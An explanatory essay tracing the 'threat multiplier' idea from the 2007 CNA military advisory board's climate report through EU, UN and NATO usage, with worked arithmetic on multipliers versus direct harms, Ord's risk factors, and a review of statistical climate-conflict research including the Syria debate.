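# "Threat multiplier": a climate security idea applied to AI

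## How climate change came to be called a threat multiplier

A threat multiplier is something that makes existing threats more likely or more damaging. The term comes from security policy, where it has mostly been applied to climate change. In 2007 a board of retired American generals and admirals used it to argue that drought, floods and rising seas would worsen existing dangers, including weak governments, fights over land and terrorism. Officials at the European Union, the United Nations and NATO adopted the phrase over the following years, and security writers now apply it to artificial intelligence as well. The officers meant something narrower than the phrase now suggests, and whether it suits AI depends a good deal on that original meaning.

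A threat multiplier worsens a baseline threat, such as a war, a terrorist group or a pandemic, that would exist anyway. Without a baseline threat, a pure multiplier does no harm. A direct source of harm, such as an asteroid, can start a harmful chain of events with no separate threat to amplify. Climate change can be either. A drought that worsens a quarrel between herders and farmers multiplies a threat, but a heat wave that kills old people in a peaceful city is a direct source of harm.

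The expression "force multiplier" is older than "threat multiplier". Soldiers use it for anything that lets a given force achieve more, such as a guided bomb that allows one aircraft to destroy a target that once took a squadron. The term describes an advantage to its user, but a threat multiplier, such as a drought, need not have a user.

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. For example, a swindler who has a chatbot write his letters is misusing it, and he was already a danger before he used it. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing something that its developers and users did not intend. It can cause harm that nobody wants, so there may be no hostile person, and no baseline threat, for the system to amplify.

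### Eleven officers and a lawyer

Sherri Goodman, the lawyer who assembled the board, worked on nuclear weapons before she turned to climate change. Her first book, published in 1983, was about the neutron bomb, and from 1987 she worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee, where her responsibilities included the nuclear weapons laboratories. After the Cold War ended, she began to worry about the pollution the laboratories had left behind, as she recalled in an interview for BuzzFeed News' *Meet The Woman Whose Two-Word Catchphrase Made the Military Care About Climate*. From 1993 to 2001, according to The Diplomat's *Threat Multiplier* (2024), she was the first deputy undersecretary of defense for environmental security.

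Much of that job was persuading soldiers that environmental rules were compatible with soldiering. In a later interview with the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, she gave the example of Fort Bragg, where training ranges had shut because the Army had failed to protect an endangered woodpecker. The solution was to treat the bird as one more obstacle in the exercise, which made the training more realistic. She later took the same approach to climate change, describing an environmental problem as something officers already have to deal with.

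After leaving the Pentagon, Goodman became general counsel of CNA, a nonprofit research organisation that advises on American military operations. The military had shown little interest in the climate since she left. When a Pentagon think tank released a climate catastrophe scenario in 2003, officials quickly played it down. In 2006, according to LSU Law's *Climate Change Threats to National Security*, CNA convened a Military Advisory Board of retired three- and four-star officers. Goodman recruited them herself, largely by telephone, from people she had known in office. She told BuzzFeed News that she asked them whether they would take a look even if they were sceptical.

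The summary of the board's report, CNA (2007), *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change*, mentions "a dozen" officers, but its list of members has eleven. Gordon Sullivan, a former Army chief of staff, chaired the board. Anthony Zinni had commanded American forces in the Middle East, and Joseph Prueher had commanded those in the Pacific before becoming ambassador to China. Richard Truly had flown the space shuttle and run NASA. Frank Bowman had directed the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, and Charles Wald had been deputy commander of US forces in Europe. The other five members were Lawrence Farrell, Paul Gaffney, Paul Kern, T. Joseph Lopez and Donald Pilling. Goodman was the board's executive director. The people who briefed the board included the NASA climate scientist James Hansen, a senior intelligence officer and a former president of an Alcoa metals business.

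According to Goodman, most members had at first never thought much about the climate, and some did not believe that industry was warming it. Farrell still saw "much uncertainty and debate" when the report came out. Truly said he had been a "total agnostic" until he went through the data on fossil fuels as head of a government energy laboratory.

The board set this disagreement aside. Its members wrote that they were "moving beyond the arguments of cause and effect", and they did not base their conclusions on any particular projection of temperature or sea level. They saw a wide range of forecasts as evidence of varying degrees of risk, which military leaders plan for without waiting for certainty. Sullivan compared this to the battlefield, where a commander who waits for complete information will act too late. The board looked 30 to 40 years ahead because new military capabilities take about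 that long to develop.

### What the board found

The report, which CNA dates to 15 April 2007, has four findings. The term "threat multiplier" appears in the second. The first is that projected climate change poses a serious threat to American national security, partly through natural disasters on a scale far beyond anything seen today. The third is that climate change will add to tensions even in stable regions, for instance through pressure on the United States and Europe to accept refugees. The fourth is that climate change and energy dependence are linked, because a solution to either affects the other.

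The officers wrote in their second finding that climate change "acts as a threat multiplier for instability" in some of the world's most volatile regions. In their covering letter they used the slightly more cautious "can act", which people have tended to forget.

The finding rests on a series of steps, each involving a problem that already existed. Many governments in Asia, Africa and the Middle East already struggle to provide food, water, shelter and order. Less rain and more extreme weather cut harvests and water supplies. People move in search of food and water, and tensions rise where they arrive. Extremists and armed groups take over where a government can no longer deliver services or control its territory. Outside powers may then send troops, either to prevent a conflict or to deal with its aftermath. The board added that a conventional threat usually comes from one actor at one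 place and time, whereas climate change could produce many chronic problems around the world at once.

Darfur, in western Sudan, was the main example. Long drought turned farmland and pasture into desert, and nomadic herders moved south in search of grazing, onto land held by farming tribes. The competition for land became violent, with population growth and ethnic, tribal and religious differences also contributing. CNA's board considered Darfur the clearest recent case of climate-related factors pushing a marginal situation "beyond the tipping point". In Somalia, alternating droughts and floods set off migrations and prolonged the instability from which warlords profited.

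Other examples were forecasts. Wald described driving through Lagos at a time of relative calm, past fires and huge heaps of rubbish, and asked what would happen to Nigeria if rising water displaced millions of people from the coast. The country was already split between Muslims and Christians and depended on oil income from a low-lying delta. In Bangladesh, about a tenth of the land lies within three feet of mean sea level. The board thought that flooding, storm surges and population growth could send millions of Bangladeshis into India, which was already building a border fence to keep them out.

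The board did not estimate how much the weather had added, or would add, to the violence in any of these cases. The cases only illustrate a mechanism, though the people who chose them had long experience of such places. The officers were often careful about this. They wrote that the sources of conflict they discussed were "certainly not solely due to climate change", that no recent war had been fought over water alone, and that shared rivers had recently led to cooperation more than to war.

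The report did not always treat climate change as only a multiplier. Its chapter on Africa describes struggles that look tribal, sectarian or nationalist as "often triggered" by shrinking water supplies or harvests, which is a stronger claim. Lopez, who had commanded NATO forces in Bosnia, said that climate change would provide the conditions to "extend the war on terror". A commentator at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, picked out Lopez's sentence at the time. The commentator called the report "priceless" for advocates of action on global warming, and some of the causal links behind its darker scenarios "contestable".

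A fair part of the report covers damage that climate or weather does by itself, with no enemy or failing state involved. The board counted more than 35,000 deaths associated with the European heat wave of 2003. Hurricane Andrew wrecked Homestead Air Force Base in Florida so thoroughly in 1992 that it never reopened. Diego Garcia, the Indian Ocean atoll from which American and British forces supply operations in the Middle East, is only a few feet above sea level at its highest point. The officers who made "threat multiplier" famous used the term for one part of the problem, the instability of fragile regions, and treated flooded bases and deadly heat separately.

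The board's five recommendations follow the same division. To address instability abroad, it recommended that the United States take a larger part in stabilising the climate and help poorer countries cope with the effects of climate change. It also recommended that the armed forces burn less fuel and assess the danger to their installations. The remaining recommendation, which the board put first, was to include climate change in national security and defence strategies.

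### A play on words

Goodman dates the term to early 2007, when the board had spent a year on its study and had a draft ready for release. She told the Wilson Center that she wanted a term that would mean something to people in national security and defence but also reach a wider public. She told BuzzFeed News that she suggested the wording to the others one day, quite casually, and it "stuck".

The link between Goodman's phrase and "force multiplier" is well attested, though mostly in other people's words. The Wilson Center's interviewer, John Milewski, described her phrase as a play on the military one and asked whether this had happened at a meeting in 2007, and she answered "That's right". The BuzzFeed reporter made the same connection and called "force multiplier" a favourite Pentagon cliché of the 1990s, applied there to everything from laser-guided bombs to satellite positioning. Accounts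 differ slightly on who deserves credit for the new term. The Diplomat names Goodman alone, while Goodman and Baudu (2023), in *Climate Change as a "Threat Multiplier"*, a history of the term for the Center for Climate and Security, attribute it to the board she led. These accounts are compatible, since she proposed the term and eleven officers put their names to it.

The phrase played on "force multiplier", which helped it reach a military audience. An officer who had heard about force multipliers throughout the 1990s would understand "threat multiplier" immediately and take it as a point about military planning. In 2006, people associated climate change with polar bears and Al Gore's film. Goodman later said that there was "nothing wrong with hugging trees", but that the climate was still a political matter in Washington, and that the new framing had made more Americans comfortable looking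 for solutions.

The term also gave the board a claim it could defend. The board could grant the usual objections to saying that climate change causes wars, that wars have many causes and that plenty of dry countries are at peace, and still maintain that climate change made things worse. Marc Levy, a political scientist at Columbia University and a lead author of the UN climate panel's chapter on conflict, took this view. He told BuzzFeed News that the officers "weren't saying climate change was driving everything", though they did hold it responsible for several threats. He thought it a crucial innovation that military leaders were the ones to say so.

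Retellings can easily lose the qualification. The same BuzzFeed article opens by stating that drought tied to global warming "had sparked war in Darfur", a stronger claim than the board had made.

### From Brussels to NATO

The report quickly drew attention. On 14 May 2007, three of the retired generals discussed it publicly with representatives of CNA and the British Embassy. The Wilson Center's summary of the event, *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (2007), already uses the looser expression "multiplier effects". In the Senate, Republican John Warner and Democrat Hillary Clinton pressed for action on the report. At their request, the Armed Services Committee asked the Defense Department to assess the security risks of climate change and include them in its strategy.

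European governments acted at almost the same time. In June 2007 the European Council, where the heads of the EU's member states meet, asked the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief for a joint study (Scheffran 2009). The resulting paper, the European Commission and the High Representative's *Climate change and international security* (2008), came out in March 2008. Dialogue Earth's *Climate change a global threat multiplier* attributes the paper to Javier Solana and Benita Ferrero-Waldner. They wrote that climate change was "best viewed as a threat multiplier which exacerbates existing trends, tensions and instability". They worried most that it could overburden states and regions "already fragile and conflict prone".

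The European finding is very close to the American one, including on fragile states. The request for the European paper came two months after the CNA report, but the dates alone don't prove that the Europeans took the phrase from it. They also used it somewhat differently. The American board had asked what climate change would mean for the United States and its forces, while Solana and Ferrero-Waldner were arguing to heads of government that the consequences went beyond humanitarian ones and directly affected European interests.

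The route from Brussels to the United Nations is easier to follow. In 2009 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, for a report on the possible security implications of climate change. The EU attached its 2008 paper to its submission. Ban's report that September also used "threat multiplier" to describe how climate change aggravates threats that arise from poverty, weak institutions and mistrust between communities. It used a companion term, "threat minimizers", for things that work in the opposite direction, such as economic development and good local government. Few people have used the companion term since, which is a pity, because the multiplier idea implies that anything that reduces the baseline threat also reduces how much climate change can add to it.

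The Pentagon at first called climate change an accelerant rather than a threat multiplier. In the 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review, the strategy document that the Defense Department then produced every four years, officials wrote that climate change alone does not cause conflict but may act as "an accelerant of instability or conflict". This repeated the board's caution in plainer terms. The 2014 review used Goodman's phrase, describing the effects of climate change as "threat multipliers that will aggravate stressors abroad", with poverty and political instability among the stressors.

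By 2014, the advisory board had begun to find its own term too weak. In an update that year, it argued that in many places the effects of climate change would be more than threat multipliers and would serve as "catalysts" of instability and conflict. Policy writing often treats the two terms as synonyms, usually with little harm. But the board evidently saw "catalyst" as the stronger term, so a document that uses it may be making a stronger claim than one that uses "multiplier".

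BuzzFeed News reported that by late 2015 President Barack Obama, the CIA, the State Department and the G7 were all using Goodman's phrase. Chuck Hagel, as defense secretary, had applied it to terrorism the year before. Levy credited Goodman with winning over the generals and admirals, and thought their support had taken "the wind out of the sails" of many people who denied climate change. That seems right for officials, but the effect is hard to find in Congress, where the parties moved further apart on the climate over the same years and the prospect of a compromise on carbon emissions disappeared.

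NATO's members adopted the phrase in their Climate Change and Security Action Plan of June 2021, which describes climate change as "a threat multiplier that impacts Alliance security". By then the phrase was standard among Western defence ministries, though scholars disputed how much it explained. The United States government turned away from climate security altogether in 2025.

The meaning of the phrase has widened since 2007, when the board applied it to instability in particular volatile regions, driven by failed harvests and migration. Someone could in principle check that claim against the record of those regions. Goodman and Baudu keep to a careful definition, in which the effects of climate change interact with existing threats and can make them worse. In her interview with the Wilson Center, however, Goodman described climate change as a multiplier of "all the other threats we face",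 including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, nuclear weapons, terrorism and cyber attacks. It is much less clear what evidence would count against this wider version, which is the one in use now that people also call AI a threat multiplier.

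## What the word "multiplier" claims

The word "multiplier", read literally, implies a testable prediction. Multiplying a large number by 1.5 adds more than multiplying a small number by 1.5. So if climate change multiplies threats in this sense, it should do the most harm where danger is already high.

### The arithmetic

Take the chance that some disaster kills more than 10,000 people in a particular country over the next ten years. As long as the probabilities are small, the total risk is roughly

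R = (m1 × b1) + (m2 × b2) + ... + s

Each b is the risk from one baseline threat, such as a civil war or an epidemic, before the multiplier acts on it. Each m is the multiplier for that threat, where 1 means no effect. The last term, s, is the risk from a direct source of harm, such as lethal heat, and is 0 for a pure multiplier.

The probabilities have to be small because adding them ignores the chance that both disasters happen. Two independent dangers of 1% each give a 1.99% chance of at least one disaster, which is close to the sum of 2%. Two dangers of 60% each would add up to 120%, but a probability can't exceed 100%.

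Each threat needs its own multiplier. A drought might double the risk of fighting over pasture without changing the risk of a reactor accident. A multiplier can also be below 1, for instance when a flood washes out the roads that an invading army needed. Goodman's later claim that climate change multiplies all the threats a country faces means that every multiplier is above 1.

Suppose a country's baseline risk is 2%, with 1.5% from civil war and 0.5% from epidemics. If climate change multiplies both by 1.5, the total rises to 3%. If climate change instead leaves both unchanged but adds a new 1% risk of its own, the total also rises to 3%. Someone who knows only that the total rose from 2% to 3% can't tell which happened.

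Looking at a more dangerous country can show whether climate change multiplies existing threats or adds a new one. If the baseline threats total 4%, multiplying them raises the total to 6%, while adding a new danger raises it to 5%. The table gives the same invented example for several baselines, and its last column shows the case where climate change does both.

| Baseline threats | Multiplier of 1.5 only | Direct source of 1% only | Both |
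|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| 4% | 6% | 5% | 7% |

In the last column, a country with baseline threats of 2% has a total risk of 4%. If its government halves those threats, the total falls to 2.5%. Removing one point of baseline threat lowers the total by 1.5 points because it also removes the multiplier's effect on that point. Even if the government removed the baseline threats entirely, a 1% risk would remain that peacemaking could not reduce.

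In real cases, the table's comparison between countries works only if the multiplier is about the same in both and the direct source doesn't do more harm in troubled places. Direct sources often do more harm there. Heat, for example, kills more people where there are few clinics, so it can look like a multiplier in the data. And once the climate has changed everywhere, researchers can't observe the baseline and have to estimate it. Statisticians can still look for the multiplier pattern in conflict data, and they do so with tests of interaction.

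Many writers who call something a threat multiplier seem to mean only that it contributes to a threat, which is a much weaker claim. A direct source of 1% also contributes to the total, so the weaker claim fits every column of the table and doesn't help predict which one applies. It is also true of almost anything. Roads, mobile phones and cheap rifles all contribute to civil wars. A writer who uses the word this way never has to name the baseline threat or consider places where it is absent.

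*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) shows what a fuller claim looks like. It examines whether wars that don't pit great powers against each other matter much for catastrophic risk, or are more than ten times less important than great-power war. It considers three dangers that smaller wars might worsen: great-power war, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over advanced AI. For each, it sets out a causal path and, where the evidence allows, turns that path into a multiplicative model. The numbers in the model are rough judgments based on past cases and existing research, made using a British intelligence scale that ties words such as "unlikely" to ranges of probability. The paper doesn't estimate the risk of great-power war itself, so it can't give a figure for how the two kinds of war compare. But readers who disagree can point to the step they think is wrong, which is hard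 to do with a bare "multiplier".

### More likely, more deadly or harder to contain

The same researchers ask whether smaller wars raise the *likelihood* of great-power war, but for terrorism they ask whether such wars raise the *expected harm*. Expected harm is probability times damage, so it can go up even if attacks don't become more frequent. A multiplier can raise the probability of a harm, its severity, or the chance that the response to it fails.

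Another invented example shows how they combine. Suppose a city has a 10% chance of a cholera epidemic in any year. Health workers contain four epidemics out of five. An epidemic kills 1,000 people if they contain it and 10,000 if they don't. The average is 280 deaths a year.

- Drought drives people to dirty wells, and the chance of an epidemic rises by half, to 15%. The average rises to 420.
- Hunger weakens people, so that half as many again die in any epidemic. The average also rises to 420.
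- The government runs out of money to pay its health workers, and they now fail three times in ten instead of two. The average rises to 370.

If all three changes happen together, the average rises to about 830 deaths, almost three times what it was, although no single change was larger than 50%.

Someone who counted only epidemics would notice the first change but miss the other two. Counting deaths per epidemic would show that epidemics had become deadlier, but to tell whether hunger or unpaid wages was to blame, they would also need to know how often containment failed.

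In 2007 the CNA board didn't distinguish between making a crisis more likely and weakening the response to it. Herders searching for pasture make a fight more likely, while a failing government weakens the response to whatever goes wrong next, including problems unrelated to the weather. Solana and Ferrero-Waldner worried mostly about the response. The weakened response may be the most plausible part of the idea, but it is hard to measure because it does no visible damage until something else goes wrong.

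In the formula for R, m includes all three effects. R is the chance of a disaster above a fixed size, so anything that makes an epidemic deadlier or harder to contain also makes it more likely to exceed that size.

### Ord's risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a more exact version of a closely related idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Existential risks threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Ord calls a condition a risk factor if it raises the probability of such a catastrophe, though it need not be one itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) also includes anything that reduces our ability to respond to one. The opposite is a security factor, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential risk factor* defines as something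 that lowers the probability. Ban Ki-moon used "threat minimizers" to mean much the same thing.

Ord measures a risk factor by how much the probability of existential catastrophe would fall if the factor dropped from its present level to the lowest level it could reach. The same method can measure how much the probability would rise if the factor got as bad as it could. Epidemiologists measure the effect of smoking in a similar way, by comparing the amount of disease in a population with the amount they would expect if nobody smoked.

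His main example is war between great powers. In an interview about the book, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he imagined a button that would rule out such a war for the next hundred years. He put the total existential risk over that period at about one in six, and guessed that the button would remove a tenth of it. That tenth is about 1.7 percentage points. He said the risk from asteroids is far below 1%. He wanted people who worry about extinction to see that easing tensions between America and China might do more to prevent it than tracking asteroids.

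Contributions measured in this way don't add up to the total, because they overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a baseline threat of 2% has two multipliers acting on it, a drought that multiplies it by 1.5 and an arms race that multiplies it by 2. The total is 6%. Ending the drought alone would lower it to 4%, a reduction of two points, and ending the arms race alone would lower it to 3%, a reduction of three. Ending both would lower it to 2%, a reduction of four points, not five. So two campaigners can each give the correct figure for their own cause, but adding the figures together would overstate the combined effect.

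A threat multiplier that bears on human extinction is a risk factor in Ord's sense, but a risk factor need not be a multiplier. Ord compares total risk, so his measure treats a factor the same way whether it multiplies an old danger or creates a new one. Great-power war has created a new one, since there was no baseline threat of nuclear war for it to multiply before 1945. Ord pointed out in an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog that great-power war was the background to the development of the atomic bomb.

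He also counts broad social conditions that few defence ministries would call threats. One example is mass unemployment, if machines take over most intellectual as well as physical work and desperate governments turn to extreme policies. He also allows for factors that raise the risk at some levels and lower it at others, which a single fixed m can't express.

Ord's term is narrower than "threat multiplier" in one respect, because he is concerned only with catastrophes that would ruin humanity's whole future. The fighting in Darfur killed a great many people but would barely count by that standard.

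Ord himself called the idea "dangerous". Once people accept that indirect effects count, they can link almost any good cause to human survival, and he worried that they would keep doing what they already liked under a grander name. "Threat multiplier" has the same weakness, and it has no measure that might help check such links.

The usefulness of Ord's own measure is debatable, because the probabilities that go into it are guesses. *A critique of The Precipice* argues that the book has several ways of judging how important a risk is but no method for combining them. One person could put AI first because it has the highest probability, while another could put nuclear war first because it could come sooner and is also a risk factor. This criticism seems fair about timing but less fair about risk factors, which Ord does put in the same units as the risks themselves. The paper is more convincing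 when it argues that experts forecast badly over decades, and that nobody can check estimates of something that has never happened.

### One thing in two roles

Ord put the chance that climate change directly causes an existential catastrophe over the century at about one in a thousand. He knew of no mechanism by which it would do so, and the figure mostly reflects his doubt that the models are good enough to rule one out. He guessed that climate change adds between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor, largely because governments that spend the century quarrelling over the climate will have less capacity to cooperate on anything else.

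How much risk a multiplier adds depends heavily on the baseline. Ord suggested that the strain of moderate climate change might raise the largest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. In the book he put the risk from AI at one in ten, so a multiplier of 1.1 would add a full percentage point. He then tried a more dramatic case, in which extreme climate change has a one in 20 chance of happening and would make some other catastrophe ten times as likely. If that catastrophe is extinction through a natural pandemic, which he put at about one in 10,000, the added risk is less than 0.005 of a percentage point. The first case adds over 200 times as much risk as the second because its baseline is so much larger.

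For the same reason, he doubted stories about "double catastrophes". If two independent disasters each have a one in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both is only one in 10,000, so such a story needs a reason why one disaster would lead to the other. He admitted that few people had tried to analyse such cases, and that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk thought climate change was a much larger danger than he did, mainly because of its indirect effects.

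War can have even more roles. The CNA board treated it as a baseline threat, and Ord treats it as a risk factor. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* treats it as a direct source of harm, with a 0.05% to 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by itself in the next century. None of these descriptions is mistaken, because "multiplier", "baseline" and "source" describe what a thing does in a particular chain of events, and the same war can end one chain and begin another. Calling something a threat multiplier therefore doesn't settle whether it could also start the harm. In the formula, a thing can have several m's above 1 and also an s above zero.

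The two roles also respond differently to new evidence. Ord later pointed out that the UN's climate panel had narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to between 2.5 and 4 degrees, and now put the chance that it was below 5 degrees at 95%. That makes extreme warming less likely, which lowers the direct risk. It has much less effect on the risk from governments quarrelling over moderate warming, and moderate warming is if anything more likely than before.

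## What climate research found when it tested the idea

Researchers who want to know whether climate change multiplies conflict have to test for an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. The simplest model of it is

conflict = constant + (p × drought) + (q × vulnerability) + (k × drought × vulnerability)

Here p is what drought adds where nobody is vulnerable, q is what vulnerability adds in a year without drought, and k is how much more a drought adds as vulnerability rises. "Vulnerability" means whatever already made the place dangerous, such as poverty or a government that shuts out some ethnic groups. The multiplier idea is right only if k is above zero. Much of the best-known research leaves k out and estimates only the average effect of the weather on everyone in the sample. That effect can be real and large even if k is zero, so it doesn't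 show that the weather multiplied existing dangers.

### Hot years and violence

In the most ambitious early synthesis, *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013) gathered 60 studies of 45 sets of conflict data, from every major region and as far back as 10,000 BCE. Their definition of conflict included domestic violence in Australia, civil war in Africa and the collapse of the Maya. For the period since 1950, their median estimate was 4% more violence between individuals and 14% more conflict between groups when the climate moved one standard deviation (roughly, a typical departure from the local average) towards warmer temperatures or more extreme rainfall. They expected most inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050.

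The researchers accepted only studies that compared a population with itself at different times, or data that they could reanalyse in that way. Nigeria in a hot year is much like Nigeria in a cool one, whereas Norway and Nigeria differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in their civil wars to the weather. The researchers also excluded results from analyses that controlled for anything the climate affects. If heat causes fighting by making people poorer, holding income constant will hide the effect.

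Of the 50 studies that used formal statistical tests, 47 found a large effect and 37 could rule out an effect of zero at the usual 95% level. The size of the effect is less certain. For violence between individuals, the estimate drops from 3.9% to 2.3% when more precise studies get more weight.

The figure of 14% sounds like a multiplier of 1.14, but the standard equation behind these studies is additive:

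conflict = (β × climate) + (a constant for each place) + (a constant for each period) + error

The constant for each place is its usual level of violence. The climate term is added to that constant, so a hot year adds the same amount of violence in a quiet province as in a violent one. The researchers calculate the percentage only afterwards, by dividing the added violence by the sample's average. Hsiang and colleagues wanted to know whether the climate affects conflict at all. The equation suits that question, but it can't show whether the climate is a multiplier or a direct source of harm.

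Some of their evidence fits badly with the CNA officers' 2007 account, in which failed harvests overwhelm weak governments. Heat was also associated with more violent crime in the United States and more retaliation between teams during American sports matches. In a Dutch experiment, it affected how readily police officers used force. None of these cases involved a failing state, and the mechanism is probably quite different from a lost harvest. In *Climate strongly affects human conflict* (2013), Hsiang compared his field to medicine in the 1930s, when doctors had statistical evidence that smoking caused lung cancer but couldn't explain why.

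Halvard Buhaug, a political scientist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, replied in 2014 with a large group of colleagues. They objected that the synthesis treated overlapping studies as independent, used an unrepresentative selection of studies, and averaged together kinds of violence and weather that had little in common. They saw no consistent effect for civil conflict alone. The objection to averaging seems the most serious for the multiplier idea, because the 14% figure for conflict between groups combines land invasions, riots and civil wars, and may not hold for any one of them. Estimates for rainfall alone also vary widely. *Identifying the impact of rainfall variability on conflicts at the monthly level* lists several studies that found no significant relationship, while the most pessimistic estimate for Africa was that unusually low rainfall raised the risk of armed conflict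 by 45%.

### Drought among people already at risk

If drought starts fights only among certain people, studies that average over everyone could disagree simply because they sampled different people. In *Climate Wars?*, Theisen, Holtermann and Buhaug had already set out a theory that drought raises the risk of civil war mainly when it strikes vulnerable and politically marginal people in farming societies. They found no significant link between drought and the outbreak of civil war in Africa between 1960 and 2004. Hsiang and colleagues reanalysed the data and also found no significant average effect, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

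The clearest positive result came from studying ethnic groups instead of countries or grid squares. In *Civil conflict sensitivity to growing season drought*, von Uexkull, Croicu and colleagues (2016) followed groups in Asia and Africa from 1989 onwards, recording whether drought hit each group's home area during the growing season and whether the group was fighting. Drought generally made little difference in what they called "naive" models, which ignore how vulnerable a group is. They then tested for interaction by letting the effect of drought vary with a group's livelihood, wealth and political standing. Under most conditions, drought still had little effect on whether a group took up arms. But it made continued violence more likely among groups that depended on farming, and among politically excluded groups in very poor countries.

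This fits the strict definition of a threat multiplier well, because drought prolonged fighting that was already under way. It gives much less support to the idea that drought starts wars. Von Uexkull and colleagues also describe a vicious circle, in which war makes a group more vulnerable to the next drought and drought makes it more vulnerable to war. A fixed multiplier acting on a fixed baseline can't represent that, because the baseline rises from one year to the next.

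In *Armed-conflict risks enhanced by climate-related disasters in ethnically fractionalized countries* (2016), Schleussner, Donges and colleagues asked a similar question about disasters, including heat waves and droughts. They used event coincidence analysis, which compares the number of outbreaks of fighting that fall close in time to a disaster with the number expected by chance. According to PreventionWeb's summary of the paper, about 9% of outbreaks between 1980 and 2010 coincided with a disaster, compared with about 23% in the most ethnically divided countries.

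Comparing divided countries with the rest is a rough test of whether disasters and existing divisions interact. Disasters didn't necessarily cause the 23% of wars in divided countries that coincided with them, since some of those wars would have broken out in the same month anyway. Schleussner and colleagues found no sign that disasters directly trigger armed conflict, and concluded only that they "might act as a threat multiplier" in several conflict-prone regions.

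In 2020 Tobias Ide of the University of Melbourne and his colleagues combined statistics with case studies (Stockholm Resilience Centre, *Risk for armed conflict increases immediately after climate-related disasters*, 2020). They found a link between disasters and conflict only in countries with large populations, relatively low economic development and ethnic groups shut out of politics (PreventionWeb, *Climate disasters increase risks of armed conflicts*). Ide called measures to make societies richer and more inclusive "no-regrets options", since they are worth having even if the climate link is weak.

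*The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, a 2024 review, describes a growing consensus that drought raises the risk of several kinds of conflict, more so for riots and fights between communities than for civil wars. The review adds that drought is not among the most important causes of conflict, and that the link appears only under certain conditions, including a lack of wells, dams and irrigation; discrimination against ethnic groups that live by farming; and old grievances that the state has done nothing about.

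The research supports a multiplier, but it is close to 1 for most people most of the time and rises where several bad conditions meet. Even this finding calls for caution, because the conditions differ somewhat from study to study (farming in one, ethnic division in another, a large population in a third), and a researcher who tests enough of them will find some that seem to matter by chance. The conditions also tend to occur in the same countries, which makes it hard to tell which of them raises the multiplier.

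### Asking the people who disagreed

Katharine Mach, then at Stanford, tried to find out how much of the dispute was real. For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Mach, Kraan and colleagues questioned 11 of the most experienced and most cited scholars in the field. The panel included Buhaug, von Uexkull and Marshall Burke, who co-wrote the 2013 synthesis. In a New Security Beat article, members of the panel described Burke and Buhaug as among the most vociferous opponents in the earlier dispute. Each expert was interviewed for six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days. The transcripts ran to 950 pages.

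The experts considered only organised armed conflict within countries, because different kinds of violence, such as suicide and world war, have very different causes. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3% to 20%. Each expert also gave a range, and all of the ranges included 10%. On average, they judged that climate had *substantially* raised the risk in 5% of past conflicts. They put the probability of a substantial increase at 13% with about 2°C of warming and 26% with about 4°C. Hendrix (2019), another of the experts, described the rise from 5% to 26% as a five-fold increase.

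The experts imagined today's societies in a hotter world and ignored any change in wealth or government, so these estimates aren't forecasts. The experts were also less certain about hotter scenarios. Individual estimates ran from 0% to 15% for past conflicts, and from 10% to 50% for the 4°C case.

The ranking of causes bears more directly on the word "multiplier". From a list of 16 factors, the experts picked out four as especially influential:

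- low economic and social development
- a weak state
- inequality between groups
- a recent history of violence

Climate came low on the list, and they were most uncertain about it. They also judged that the four main causes respond relatively little to climate. The causes that respond most, economic shocks and dependence on natural resources, matter much less for conflict overall. In the earlier formula, climate seems to have had its larger multipliers on the smaller baselines. That would explain how careful people can find a real effect in the data and still consider climate a minor cause of war.

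The panel had low confidence in the mechanisms linking climate to conflict. Scarcity can lead people to fight, but it can also lead them to share water fairly, or leave an armed group with too little food to keep operating. The experts estimated a 67% probability that investment in addressing known causes of conflict could have reduced the climate-related risk in past conflicts, and a 57% probability that it could do so in a world 4°C hotter. The first estimate fits the multiplier idea reasonably well, because reducing the other causes of conflict leaves less risk for climate to multiply.

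None of this tests whether climate interacts with other causes of conflict. The figures are judgments by people who had read the research, and Mach and colleagues list that interaction among the things researchers still understand poorly. Hulme, in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage*, also points out that their study switches between "climate" and "climate change". The 3% to 20% estimate covers every drought and flood of the past century, including those that would have happened without any warming. Most of the statistical work likewise shows that weather can worsen conflict, and climate change does so only to the extent that it changes the weather.

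### Syria

A severe drought lasting several years preceded the civil war in Syria, and it became the standard example of climate change contributing to a war. In the best-known version of the case, published in 2015, Colin Kelley and colleagues argued that global warming had made such a drought more likely. In their account, farming families left the north-east when the harvests failed and moved to the outskirts of the cities, where refugees from Iraq already crowded poor districts and the government did little to help. They argued that discontent in those districts helped to start the uprising of 2011.

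Other writers differ in how strongly they state the conclusion. *An Analysis of Large-Scale Forced Migration in Africa* credits the water researcher Peter Gleick with showing that climate change and scarce water became "a major driver" of the war. The Strauss Center's *Busby Discusses Actorless Threats and the Work Ahead for the Biden Administration* says only that some experts believe the drought helped cause the war by driving the people it hurt to protest. Either account could describe a threat multiplier, though they disagree about how much the drought mattered.

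In 2017, Jan Selby and colleagues, including Hulme, disputed every step of the argument. They found no clear evidence that human-caused warming had contributed to the drought. They also argued that the drought had displaced far fewer people than others claimed, and that there was no solid evidence linking those migrants to the start of the war. An argument with several steps is vulnerable to this kind of criticism because every step has to be right. As an illustration, if each of three steps independently has a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 34%.

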